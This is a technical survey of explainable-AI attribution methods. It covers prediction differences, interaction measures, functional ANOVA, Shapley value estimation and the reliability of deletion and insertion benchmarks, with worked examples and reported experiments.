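a² + 3b + sin(πc) − d³/2 + 2 · sign(a) · |b|

The researchers trained the random forest on 3,600 cases with independent attributes and used 200 draws per average. The shielded effect of b was close to the straight line 3b, as expected, because the last term averages out over positive and negative values of a. The shielded effect of a jumped at zero. Since |b| is never negative, a positive a always raises the last term, so part of that term belongs to a alone. The researchers nevertheless call the jump spurious. The joint effect showed the rest of the last term, including the sharp change where a switches sign.

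The researchers knew which pair to examine and judged the plots by eye, so the experiment doesn't show how often the measure would find an unknown interaction or report a false one. Oh later tested this using essentially the same measure with independent averaging. He added known interactions to formulas with eight attributes. If a formula contained k interacting pairs, he checked how many of the k highest-scoring pairs were real. When he applied the measure to the formulas themselves, it was right 99.8% of the time and gave pairs without an interaction a score of zero. The table compares its accuracy with that of a Shapley interaction index on models trained on data from the formulas.

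| Model | Four-average measure | Shapley interaction index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 86% | 95% |
| Random forest | 89% | 94% |
| Boosted trees | 91% | 94% |

The measure's performance dropped most when several interactions were present at once, because sampling noise could then hide the weaker ones. Some of the errors also come from the models, which can learn interactions that the formula doesn't contain.

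Blücher and colleagues' second experiment, the analysis of handwritten digits described earlier, paired the highest-scoring patch with each of the others. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection, and the neural network classified 97.8% of them correctly. Few joint effects were strong, and many of the strong ones involved neighbouring patches. In a picture of a five, the network seemed to combine the upper left corner of the digit with the blank area at the bottom right. When an autoencoder generated the replacements, the maps were similar but had fewer strong effects.

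These maps are plausible, but nobody knows which patches the network combines, so there is no correct answer to compare them with. Sampling the two patches separately also fills them with content from different pictures, so some of the strong effects between neighbouring patches could reflect broken strokes that the network never saw in training.

To make a comparison with Shapley interaction values, the researchers switched to a random forest of 100 trees, because a fast program for computing these values existed only for tree-based models. The forest classified 95% of the digits correctly. The two methods gave similar maps after the researchers allowed for the opposite sign. They say the maps agreed across the whole test set, not just in the printed examples, but they had no systematic way to measure this. Both methods also work by removing attributes, so they could agree because they share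 an error.

The last experiment used the five bird photographs and a VGG network trained to recognise species. Some of the strongest joint effects linked regions that were far apart, and Blücher and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of more complex reasoning. The photographs show that the method is practical for large images, but they are much weaker evidence about how the network recognises birds, because each draw filled a removed region with a single colour taken from the picture. The network may have been responding to these flat blocks of colour, and the researchers left the effect of the replacement method for later work. For one photograph, the network assigned a probability of only 0.15 to the class being explained.

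### The measure within functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance) is a standard way to divide a function into separate and joint parts. It writes the model as a constant plus a term for each attribute, each pair, each set of three, and so on. The term for a set is the average prediction when only the attributes in that set are known, minus the terms for all its smaller subsets.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify interaction measures by the terms they include. A *pure* interaction between two attributes is just the term for that pair. A *full* interaction adds every larger term that contains the pair, and a *partial* one adds only a share of each. One of their examples is

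f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where the attributes are independent and average zero. The pure interaction between the first two is x₁x₂, and the full interaction is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. For the input (1, 1, −1), the pure interaction is 1 and the full interaction is 0. Both are correct. With x₃ fixed at −1, the two products cancel and the model simply adds x₁ and x₂, so the pair doesn't interact in this prediction. It does interact when x₃ is unknown.

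Blücher and colleagues' shielded joint effect is a full interaction because all the other attributes keep their values. Gosiewska and Biecek's own measure is a pure interaction because it treats all the other attributes as unknown, so in the Titanic example it would also average over the boy's sex.

Fumagalli and colleagues classify the PredDiff measure under functional ANOVA with conditional averaging, but the two don't match exactly. For the model Y + Z with correlated attributes, this version of functional ANOVA gives an interaction of −3.6, whereas Blücher and colleagues designed their formula to give zero. For models that predict a quantity, the two agree if Y and Z are independent given the remaining attributes. With independent averaging throughout, the shielded joint effect exactly matches the corresponding version of functional ANOVA, provided the analyst draws the replacements for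 Y and Z together.

Blücher and colleagues derived the ordinary split differently, by measuring every change from the actual input instead of from an average. They chose the input as the reference point because the separate effects then stay close to the usual prediction differences, and because any other point might be unrealistic. This choice also requires less computation than a complete functional ANOVA, which would need averages over many attributes at once.

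The Shapley interaction index computes the same four-term difference but averages it over contexts of every size, from none of the other attributes known to all of them. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) separates this average by the number of known attributes. Blücher and colleagues' measure corresponds to the case where all the other attributes are known. For the input (1, 1, −1), the index gives 0.5, halfway between the pure and the full interaction.

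## Scoring an attribute when other attributes are unknown too

An ordinary prediction difference measures an attribute's effect while every other attribute is known, so both values in 1 OR 1 score zero. Blücher and colleagues' interaction measure detects the joint effect, but only for sets the analyst has already chosen. A more general remedy is to test each attribute while other attributes are unknown too. Jindong Gu and Volker Tresp score an attribute with all the others unknown. Sejong Oh compares an attribute's effect when nothing else is known with its effect when everything else is known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average an attribute's effect over all combinations of known and unknown attributes, which leads to Shapley values.

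### Keeping only the attribute itself

Gu and Tresp designed *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* for saturated classifiers, whose output hardly changes when part of the evidence disappears. For each attribute j, they remove everything else and measure the loss:

loss(j) = f(x) − f(x with only j known)

The loss belongs to the other n − 1 attributes as a group, so Gu and Tresp divide it equally among them. An attribute's score is the sum of its shares:

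score of attribute i = Σ loss(j) / (n − 1), over every j other than i

Gu and Tresp use the example of the classifier max(x₁, x₂, x₃) with the input (1, 1, 0), for which all three ordinary scores are zero. Knowing only x₁, or only x₂, is enough to predict 1, so loss(1) and loss(2) are zero. They take the prediction to be 0 when only x₃ is known, so loss(3) is 1. They split this loss between x₁ and x₂, which gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

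That prediction of 0 is correct only if unknown inputs are treated as 0, but Gu and Tresp's formula averages over the values that the unknown attributes could take. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 with probability 0.75. The prediction with only x₃ known is then 0.75, loss(3) is 0.25, and the scores are 1/8, 1/8 and 0. These scores are a quarter of the earlier ones, but the ranking is the same.

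The example works only because it includes x₃. In 1 OR 1, either value alone keeps the prediction at 1, so both losses and both scores are zero. With two attributes, removing all but one means removing the other, so the contextual score is the ordinary prediction difference. The method gives only zeros whenever each attribute is enough by itself to keep the prediction unchanged.

Dividing the losses equally also gives credit to attributes that the model ignores. If the model computes the AND of two attributes that are both 1 and ignores a third, the contextual scores are 0.625, 0.625 and 0.5. Only the differences between scores are informative. Gu and Tresp note that these scores rank attributes in the same order as f(x with only i known). They reject that simpler score because a probability can't be negative and so can't show evidence against a class. Subtracting the average prediction with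 nothing known would allow negative scores, and under independent averaging it would also give an ignored attribute a score of zero.

A ranking based on single known attributes can miss attributes that are needed together. For example, if the class is 1 when an odd number of three bits are 1, knowing one bit leaves the probability of class 1 at 0.5. For an input in class 1, all three bits get a contextual score of 0.5, and so does a fourth attribute that the model ignores. Ordinary prediction differences do separate the three bits from the ignored attribute.

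For images, averaging over everything outside a patch would require a generative model of whole photographs. Gu and Tresp's contextual method instead cuts out a square patch, enlarges it to the network's full input size and classifies it by itself. With patches 20 pixels wide and steps of 5 pixels, a 224 by 224 image requires about 1,700 network runs, compared with 420,250 for the sliding-patch method with patches of that size. Explaining one prediction of the 16-layer VGG network took 42.68 seconds with the contextual method and 86.62 minutes with the ordinary method. The contextual method was also about 120 times faster on the other networks they timed on a graphics processor.

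The shortcut requires the classifier to recognise an object from a small piece at an unfamiliar size and position, since a 20-pixel patch covers less than 1% of the image and is enlarged to eleven times its width. Gu and Tresp say that the method works best with classifiers that tolerate such changes, and they rule it out for MNIST digits, which are always centred. The shortcut also departs from the formula, which averages over possible surroundings, because the network classifies the enlarged patch without any surroundings. An enlarged patch of stripes, for example, could be a zebra or a curtain.

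On photographs, the ordinary method marked grass as evidence for "tiger", while the contextual map highlighted the animal. Gu and Tresp also took 1,000 images and covered a 9 by 9 patch at each map's highest-scoring pixel. The log odds fell more with the contextual maps than with the ordinary ones. Negative evidence is harder to locate. If a patch alone gets a higher probability than the whole image, the method spreads the difference over everything outside the patch, so irrelevant areas get similar negative scores, as Gu and Tresp acknowledge.

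### Comparing an attribute alone and in context

Sejong Oh's *How do features act in an individual prediction?* keeps the ordinary prediction difference and adds a second measurement of the same attribute. It uses the same four model states as his screening procedure: f(x) for the input, f(z) for a background case from the training data, f(x with zᵢ) for the input with attribute i taken from the background case, and f(z with xᵢ) for the reverse.

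Averaging over many background cases gives three effects. The *in-context effect* is f(x) − f(x with zᵢ), the prediction difference under independent averaging. The *standalone effect* is f(z with xᵢ) − f(z), the change when attribute i becomes known and no other attribute is. The *effect of the rest* is f(x with zᵢ) − f(z), the change when every attribute except i becomes known. The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect.

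Oh turns these numbers into six labels, using a threshold τ for the smallest effect worth reporting. By default, τ is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over the background cases. The label comes from the first rule that fits.

| Label | Rule | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive | standalone and in-context effects both at most τ | no effect worth reporting |
| Standalone | interaction at most τ, or at most a tenth of the larger effect | same effect alone and in context |
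| Reversed | the two effects have opposite signs | the other attributes turn the effect round |
| Amplified | the in-context effect is larger | the other attributes strengthen it |
| Redundant | the in-context effect is smaller, and the rest supplies at least half of what is lost | substitution |
| Gated | the in-context effect is smaller, and the rest does not make up for it | another attribute blocks it |

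In one of Oh's formulas, 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, the direction of x₁'s effect can reverse once x₂ is known. If both attributes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each unit of x₁ raises the output by 0.5 on average when x₂ is unknown, but lowers it by 0.7 when x₂ is known to be 0.9.

The effect of the rest tells substitution from gating when the interaction is the same, as it is for the first value in 1 OR 1 and 1 AND 0:

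| Effect of the first value | 1 OR 1 | 1 AND 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| In context | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the rest | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Label | redundant | gated |

In 1 OR 1, both values push the prediction in the same direction, and the second fully replaces the first. In 1 AND 0, the values push in opposite directions. The 0 is labeled "amplified" because it lowers the prediction by 0.5 when the first value is known to be 1, but by only 0.25 when the first value is unknown.

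Since the labels depend on averages, they can miss an attribute whose effects cancel. For the rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) and the input (0, 0, 1, 0), A₁ has a standalone effect of −0.25 and an in-context effect of 0, so its label is "redundant". A₂ has no effect on average either alone or in context, because a known A₂ matches an unknown A₃ half the time. It therefore gets the label "inactive", the same as A₄, which the model ignores. The average absolute interaction, which Oh uses for screening, distinguishes A₂ from A₄.

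Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on data from known formulas, which determine the correct labels. He compared them with labels from three versions of a Shapley interaction index. The first version used only the attribute's own score and its interaction with its partner. The second added the total score of all the other attributes. The third was given information on which attribute was the partner and the sign of the partner's effect.

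| Source of the label | Amplified | Reversed | Standalone | Gated | Redundant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oh's four model states | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% | 74% |
| Shapley index alone | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley index with the rest | 98% | 100% | 95% | 73% | 89% |
| Shapley index with the partner | 99% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 99% |

The zeros in the second row show that the strength and sign of an interaction don't identify its kind. But the third row shows that Oh's rules don't need his measurements, since they work slightly better overall with Shapley scores (88% to 91% correct, depending on the model, against 86% to 88%). Oh presents the labels as his main contribution and doesn't claim better detection. His method found interacting pairs less accurately than the Shapley index did, and it took 1.4 to 15 times as long to explain all the attributes as a standard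 sampling program for Shapley values.

The labels also depend on the threshold τ. With the default τ, 95% of the labels on trained models agreed with those Oh calculated from the true formula. With a τ one tenth as large, 60% to 70% did, because small irregularities in the trained models then counted as effects.

In a random forest that predicts medical charges, smoking had an average standalone effect of about $18,800 among the smokers Oh examined. The interaction added about $7,200 for those with a body mass index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for the others, so the in-context effect was roughly $26,000 for the first group and $10,000 for the second. A prediction difference would give either figure correctly, but it must be compared with the standalone effect to show whether the rest of the person's record raised or lowered it.

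### Averaging over every order

With more than two attributes, an attribute's effect sometimes appears only when some of the others are known. For example, in the input (0, 0, 1, 0), A₂ matters when A₃ is known and A₁ is not. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore consider every subset of the attributes.

We write v(S) for the average prediction when only the attributes in the set S are known. The total to explain is the prediction minus v(∅), the average prediction when no attributes are known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko split this total into one joint effect for each subset of the attributes, calculated in the same way as the terms of functional ANOVA. They divide each joint effect equally among the attributes in its subset, reasoning that the effect would not exist without all of them.

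In 1 OR 1, these effects are the same as in the shielded split: 1/4 for each value alone and −1/4 for the two together. Each value gets half of the joint effect, so its score is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that this division gives the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group among its members. The usual formula is

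Shapley value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and s is the number of attributes in S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the sum averages the change in the prediction over every order.

For (0, 0, 1, 0), the prediction is 0 and the average prediction is 1/4, so the total to explain is −1/4. A₄ never changes anything and can be left out, which leaves six orders:

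| Order | Change from A₁ | Change from A₂ | Change from A₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Average | −1/6 | −1/24 | −1/24 |

In each order, the prediction falls to 0 as soon as A₁ is known or A₂ and A₃ are both known, and the attribute that causes the fall gets all the credit. A₁ can cause it alone, so its score is four times that of A₂ or A₃. All three attributes that the model uses now have nonzero scores.

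Four properties together single out the Shapley value. The scores add up to the total, attributes with identical effects in every context get equal scores, an attribute that never changes v scores zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The other methods lack at least one of these properties:

| Method, for (0, 0, 1, 0) | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
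| Prediction difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contextual score | −1/4 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −3/4 |
| Standalone effect | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Shapley value | −1/6 | −1/24 | −1/24 | 0 | −1/4 |

The standalone effects add up to the total here by coincidence. In 1 OR 1 they add up to 0.5, twice the total.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 version averages uniformly, giving every possible value of an unknown attribute the same weight. Their 2013 paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, allows other weights but still assumes that the attributes are independent. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits them with bringing Shapley values to machine learning and says that wide adoption came after SHAP was published in 2017.

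### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical, and each v(S) is itself an average over many inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid both problems by sampling orders and replacement values together. To score attribute i, their algorithm repeats these steps m times:

1. Put the attributes in a random order and draw a random case w.
2. Build an input that takes the values of x for attribute i and every attribute before it in the order, and the values of w for the rest.
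3. Build a second input that is the same except that attribute i also comes from w.
4. Run the model on both inputs and subtract the second prediction from the first.

The average of the m differences estimates the Shapley value. Suppose the algorithm is scoring A₂ in (0, 0, 1, 0) and draws the order A₃, A₂, A₁, A₄ and the case (1, 1, 0, 0). The two inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0), with predictions 0 and 1, so the difference is −1. The true score is −1/24, so one sample can be far off. Robnik-Šikonja notes that numerical attributes need no division into intervals, because the replacement values come directly from the data.

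The number of samples needed for an error below e is

m = Z²σ² / e²

where σ² is the variance of the differences and Z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. For an error of 0.01, Štrumbelj and Kononenko put the worst case at about 65,000 samples per attribute, however many attributes there are. The variance is usually much smaller. For A₂ in the example it is about 0.12, and 8,000 samples are enough. In their experiments with small artificial datasets, about a thousand samples per attribute already gave reasonably low errors.

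The worst-case figure applies to each attribute separately, so the total grows with the number of attributes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's largest dataset, on irregular heartbeats, had 279 attributes. In the worst case, explaining one prediction would take 18 million samples, or 36 million runs of the model. Each run also takes longer with more attributes. The actual variances were small, but explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes classifier still took over an hour on a laptop. Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred attributes.

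An error of 0.01 may also be too large for such a dataset. If the prediction exceeds the average prediction by 0.5 and all 279 scores are positive, the average score is 0.0018. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take a hundred times as many samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that few people could make sense of an explanation with more than a hundred attributes anyway.

Their 2013 paper saves some work by sampling more where the variance is higher. After drawing a minimum number of samples for each attribute, the program gives each further sample to the attribute whose expected error would fall the most. The total squared error is smallest when an attribute whose differences have four times the standard deviation of another's gets four times as many samples.

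Using the same order for all the attributes saves more runs. The program starts from the random case w and switches the attributes to their values in x one at a time. This takes n + 1 runs and gives one difference for every attribute, whereas sampling each attribute separately takes 2n. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) points out that the estimated scores then have exactly the right sum for any number of orders, because the intermediate predictions cancel. With random background cases, that sum is f(x) minus the average prediction for the cases drawn.

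### Newer estimators

More recent methods choose the sets more carefully. Many use *paired sampling*, which evaluates each set together with its complement, the set of all the other attributes. With two attributes, the reason is easy to see. The Shapley value of the first can be written as

½ [v(both) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(first) − v(second)]

so it depends only on differences between complementary sets. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that the same holds for any number of attributes. Their method, OddSHAP, fits a formula with selected joint effects to these differences and calculates the Shapley values from the formula.

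With about 100 set evaluations per attribute, OddSHAP had a smaller mean squared error than sampling of random orders on all eight tasks tested, which had 14 to 101 attributes. Its error was between 9 and 81 times smaller on seven of the tasks and about 10,000 times smaller on the eighth. However, one evaluation can take many runs of the model. On the tasks with tabular data, each evaluation averaged over 50 background cases, so the 11,126 evaluations for the largest of these took more than half a million runs.

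The best estimator also depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares paired versions of order sampling and KernelSHAP on an example with ten attributes. Order sampling was clearly more precise for the same number of samples, but each of its samples took 20 evaluations. The paper recommends KernelSHAP when evaluations account for most of the computation.

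*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose which sets to evaluate next. It fits a statistical model that predicts v(S) for untested sets and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. It then picks the pair of complementary sets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. On 15 tasks with 13 to 111 attributes, it was the most accurate method on average for every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

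Choosing the sets also takes time, up to about 15 minutes for the larger tasks at 8,192 evaluations. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if each evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG does if each takes a tenth of a second or more. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG on a task with 1,024 attributes, but they leave open whether its advantage in accuracy lasts at that size. Estimation is unnecessary for decision trees and collections of them, because TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees, often in a fraction of a second.

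### What a single Shapley value hides

The main practical advantage of Shapley values is that they add up to the total change, so a reader can treat them as shares of it. In the three-bit rule, the ordinary scores add up to three times the total change, while the Shapley values are 1/6 each and add up to the total of 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, but warns that users can find it hard to interpret.

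The difficulty arises partly because each score combines an attribute's own effect with its shares of the joint effects. For example, the model ½ + x₁/4 + x₂/4 has no interactions. For the input (1, 1), with equally likely values, it has the same prediction, average prediction and Shapley values (1/8 each) as x₁ OR x₂. But if one value becomes unknown, its prediction falls by 1/8, while the prediction of x₁ OR x₂ doesn't change. A user who expects the prediction to fall by an attribute's Shapley value would therefore be right only about the model without interactions.

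The Shapley value also hides gating. With two attributes, it is the average of Oh's standalone and in-context effects. In 1 AND 0, the second value completely blocks the first, which has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. The first value therefore scores 1/8, the same as in 1 OR 1.

The same problem arises with real data. Oh trained random forests on four datasets and looked at pairs of attributes whose Shapley values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. The two attributes had different labels in 45% to 57% of these pairs, depending on the dataset. In two wines, alcohol had Shapley values of 0.170 and 0.175, but its effect was standalone in one and amplified in the other.

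Shapley values can also be very small when much of the evidence is redundant. If any one of ten attributes is enough for a prediction of 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average prediction is 1,023/1,024. When all ten are 1, their Shapley values add up to 1/1,024, so each is about 0.0001. These scores are positive, but a sampling error of 0.01 would hide them.

Even an exact positive score can mislead someone deciding which inputs to keep. The two tests in the earlier hospital example are equivalent, so the hospital would see two equal Shapley values and might conclude that it needs both.

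## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Prediction differences, contextual scores and Shapley values can each give the same attribute a different score, and real data seldom comes with correct scores to check them against. For this reason, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, call automatic evaluation of explanations an unsolved problem. Analysts can still test the scores on cases built to have known answers, remove the top-scored parts and see how the output changes, or repeat the calculation with different settings.

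### Data with known answers

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko generated their own data for the 2008 paper. They made five artificial datasets from rules they had chosen, used 1,000 inputs for training and 1,000 for testing, and trained models with five learning algorithms. They then compared the method's scores with the scores they considered correct. Apart from scaling, their measure is a Euclidean distance:

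distance = √ Σᵢ (correct score of i − computed score of i)²

A distance of 0 means the computed scores match the correct ones exactly. For the model best suited to each dataset, the distances were 0.06, 0.01, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.16.

The best-suited models matter most, because even a perfect description of a model that has learned the rule badly will be far from the correct scores. The small distances are good evidence that the scores follow a model closely when it has learned a rule of the kind tested.

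None of the five datasets contains a disjunction, the case that Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used against the method. The researchers also chose the "correct" scores themselves, and for a disjunction that choice would have decided the result. In 1 OR 1, each value has a prediction difference of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/8, and both numbers are correct by their own definitions. An experiment with known answers can show that a program computes the scores someone has decided are correct.

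The FunnyBirds dataset applies this approach to images. Its pictures of birds are synthetic, so a user can delete a whole part, such as the beak, without inventing a patch to cover the hole. The change in a network's output shows how much the network depended on the beak. However, this change is itself a prediction difference. If a network could recognise a species by either its beak or its feet, deleting only one of them would change nothing, and an explanation that credited both would look wrong.

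For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which the analyst plants a shortcut in real data. The analyst might add a nonsense word to most of the positive reviews in a training set, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the word gets one of the highest scores. The correct answer is known only for that word. The choice of test reviews also matters, because in a plainly positive review, the nonsense word and the rest of the text can each be enough for a positive prediction.

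A weaker test can be used when the right answer isn't known. The analyst replaces the model's weights with random numbers, or trains a new model on shuffled labels, and computes the scores again. Scores that stay the same can't reflect what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that two gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the random-weights test, and they call these checks necessary but not sufficient.

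Prediction differences depend on the model's outputs, so they should usually pass the check of randomizing the model's weights. The check is still worth running on image maps made with conditional averaging, because these maps give low scores to patches that are easy to predict from their surroundings, whatever the network does. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the image and remain when the weights are random.

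### Removing the parts with the highest scores

The most common test on real data is the deletion test. The analyst replaces the highest-scored part of the input, then the next highest, and so on, and runs the model after each step. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly. The result is the average output over all the steps, which is the area under the curve, and lower is better. An insertion test starts from an input with everything replaced and restores the highest-scored parts first, so higher is better.

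We can run the deletion test on the 1 OR 1 example by adding a third attribute that the model ignores and replacing removed values with 0. If the two useful attributes are removed first, the outputs, starting before any removal, are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. If the ignored attribute is removed first or second, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Shapley values always rank the useful attributes first. Prediction differences are zero for all three attributes, so the order is random and the expected average is 0.67. The deletion test therefore detects the method's failure with substitutes, but only because it removes more than one attribute. After a single removal, the output is always 1.

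*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, by Gu and Tresp, compares maps on 1,000 images by removing only one 9 by 9 patch from each image and filling it with a constant mean colour. The contextual maps did better than the ordinary maps and those from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the image. They were comparable to maps from guided backpropagation, but that method is one of the two that failed the random-weights check.

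Gu and Tresp describe this as an approximate evaluation, since nobody knows the true explanations. It is also an odd test for their purpose, because the patch covers less than 0.2% of the image and they had argued that many networks' outputs hardly change when a zebra's head is removed from the image. In a saturated network, a test on one small patch may be little help in judging which map is better.

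### Testing one removal method with another

The fall in log odds that Gu and Tresp measured is the covered patch's weight of evidence, computed with a single replacement instead of an average, so their test is a cruder form of prediction difference analysis. The ordinary method lost this test even though it looks for patches whose removal lowers the output. It may have lost because it had filled the patches with plausible content, while the test used a flat colour, or because its pixel scores average over many overlapping patches.

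If the test had used the same patches and replacements as the scores, the ordinary method would have won automatically. With different replacements, removing a single part mainly tests whether the two replacement methods agree. Removing many parts in sequence also tests their joint effects, which the single scores don't determine.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that even for a linear model, the choice of replacement can determine which ranking of the attributes scores best. If the test replaces values with zero, the best ranking puts the attributes with the largest product of weight and value first. If it adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the best ranking depends only on the weights.

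For example, suppose a model adds 3 times the first attribute to the second, and the input is (2, 5), so the output is 11. With zeros, removing the first attribute lowers the output to 5 and removing the second lowers it to 6, so the first should rank higher. With noise, which averages 0.5, disturbing the first raises the output to 12.5 on average and disturbing the second raises it to 11.5. The curve is then lower if the second goes first. (Picard and colleagues' proof concludes that the largest weights should go first under noise, but as the example shows, positive noise makes the smallest weights the best choice. Their main point holds in either direction.)

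They found the same instability in a ResNet50 network. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. A high insertion score may therefore mostly reflect how quickly a method restores something the network recognises.

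More realistic replacements can instead fail to remove the evidence the network uses. Suppose a network identifies a husky only by the snow behind it. A program that fills gaps realistically will replace the snow with more snow, and when the dog is removed, it will fill that gap with snow too. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead generate an artificial image that produces almost no activity in the next-to-last layer, and use it as the filler. This filler removed information more effectively than existing ones and stayed closer to the training data. But each image suits only one network, and the optimisation that produces it may not find the best one.

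### Forty versions of one test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how often these choices change the ranking of explanation methods. "Pixel flipping" is their name for deletion tests on images. They combined five replacement methods, four numbers of regions per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two networks to get 40 versions of the test. On 100 photographs, removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the same explanation methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. They point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing a suitable version.

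They address this by running the test in both directions and using the area between the two curves. The area is large if removing the highest-scored regions first lowers the output quickly and removing the lowest-scored first leaves it high. A random ordering of the regions scores zero on average, however much damage the replacements do. This reduced the number of different rankings of the methods to seven, and these disagreed only about neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

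Picard and colleagues tried the combined measure with 12 explanation methods and 10 replacements, and found it as unstable as the separate tests. They suggest that the earlier study included too few replacements that remove a lot of information. The combined measure is probably an improvement for the range of replacements that Blücher and colleagues tested, but users still have to choose a replacement.

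Blücher and colleagues also compared PredDiff with other methods, using 25 regions per image. For the first column, they used the combined measure and filled each gap from the surrounding pixels with a simple program. For the second, they used only the order that removes the most important regions first, and filled the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates realistic content. The second column shows the improvement over a random order. Higher is better in both columns, but their scales differ.

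| Method | Both directions, simple filling | Most important first, diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values, best version | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| One region added to an empty image | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network and needs only one such pass per image. It did slightly better than PredDiff in both tests.

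In the first test, PredDiff and the best Shapley version filled gaps with the same program as the test. Blücher and colleagues checked how much this helps Shapley values, and the matching version was best or very nearly best each time. A mismatch worsened the score by up to 0.07, more than three times the gap between PredDiff and relevance propagation in the first column. In the second test, no method filled gaps the same way as the test, and Shapley values' lead over relevance propagation almost disappeared. Part of that change may come from the different measure.

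The researchers are reassured that Shapley values with the mean colour still beat the best alternative in the first test, but those values didn't beat it in the second. Even mismatched Shapley values resemble the test in that both remove regions in combination. The table is good evidence that Shapley values predict the results of further removals better than PredDiff does, but weaker evidence about which method explains the network better.

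### What newer evaluations do about it

These results have only partly changed practice. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses nine measures, but computes both its deletion and insertion curves by replacing pixels with a single mean colour. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tests with two replacements because the results are known to be sensitive to this choice. However, its own explanation method directly optimises the gap between the insertion and deletion curves. A good result on those curves therefore shows that the optimisation worked, and other evidence is needed to support the method.

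*From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the choice of settings as a way to attack an evaluation. Seemingly harmless adjustments to the settings produced large changes in the outcome across several datasets, models and explanation methods. The paper recommends ranking methods over many settings, which makes it harder to pick a favourable setting.

Some tests used with language models remove more of a word the higher its score, so they remove more text for a method that gives moderate scores to many words than for one that gives high scores to a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise methods unfairly, and adjusts for the expected loss of information.

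Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. In the remove-and-retrain test, the analyst deletes the highest-scored parts of every input, trains a new model on what remains and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop after random deletion. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. But if another attribute carries the same information as the deleted one, as in the iris example, the new model can use that instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and a correct score looks wrong. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the remaining pixels from the information in the shape of the deleted area, since the new network can identify a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

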